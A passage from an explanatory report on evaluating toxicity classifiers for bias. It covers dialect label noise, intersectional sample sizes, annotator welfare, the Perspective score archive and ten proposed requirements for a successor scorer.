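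Labelling toxic text can also distress annotators, especially members of the group under attack. Measuring the false positive rate exposes them to little of it, because the rate depends only on harmless texts, which make up most of a random sample of a modern model's output. Measuring detection rates does require toxic text, and existing collections such as HateCheck can supply some of it, though Sabadin and colleagues point out that scorers may have trained on HateCheck, which has been public since 2021. Evaluators could also ask members of the targeted group to judge only texts that outsiders are likely to misread, such as those with reclaimed slurs.

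Privacy is harder to protect, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluations of generated text avoid part of the problem, since the texts have no human author whose race or religion anyone needs to know. But if only two annotators belong to a group, publishing their individual judgements with their group membership comes close to identifying them. Evaluators may have to publish totals for small groups and give the individual records only to researchers who agree to protect them.

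Another objection is that labels such as "AAE" are crude, particularly when software infers them. Suppose two dialects have false positive rates of 6% and 2%, but a fifth of the texts in each sample belong to the other dialect. The measured rates are then 5.2% and 2.8%, and the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. Labeling errors can also exaggerate a gap, for example if the software treats swearing as a sign of AAE. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows how to calculate a plausible range for the bias caused by inaccurate group labels. If speakers write the test texts, evaluators at least know which dialect the writers intended.

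People also belong to several groups at once, and a scorer might treat text about black women differently from text about black men or white women. Five dialects and eight identity groups make 40 combinations, which would require 16,000 texts at 200 harmless and 200 toxic texts each. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out combinations with too few texts further marginalises people who are already marginalised, so it is better to publish the small samples with their intervals. If a scorer flags none of 20 harmless texts about a group, the interval for its false positive rate still reaches 16%, which shows readers that the test was too small to rule out a serious problem.

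### Perspective's archive and its successor

Hartmann and colleagues published an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It contains only record identifiers, scores and query details, not the texts. Omitting the texts respects the datasets' licences and limits the spread of abusive material, but researchers have to get them from the original sources, where some posts may have disappeared.

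Researchers cannot use the archive to score the output of future models or to recover the scores that earlier versions of Perspective would have given. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it only for comparisons with past work. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers. Anyone who still has access to Perspective can score other texts until the service closes, but Jigsaw handled access requests only until February.

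Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about how to run it.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind each result, with a citable version |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that measure stops applying |
| Contextuality | Consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
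| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Report performance separately for every language |
| Independence | Stay open-source, free of any vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and annotation scheme to outside audits |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
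| Accountability | Undergo continuous audits and publish both the findings and the remedies |
| Sustainability | Draw on several funders, so that it survives if one withdraws |

The list would prevent many of the problems that researchers had with Perspective, but its multilinguality requirement does not cover dialects. A scorer could meet that requirement with a single figure for English even if it flagged harmless AAE twice as often as standard English. Extending the requirement to dialects, with both error rates reported for each, would fix this.

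Nobody has built a scorer that meets all ten, and Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate what one would cost. They consider funding a serious obstacle, because research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began at Meta, is a precedent for saving a company's research tool. It moved to the non-profit consortium MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent body that could take over such tools.

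They also ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models for each language and its annotation guidelines. Researchers could use the German model to investigate why Perspective scored German text so much higher than the same text in English.
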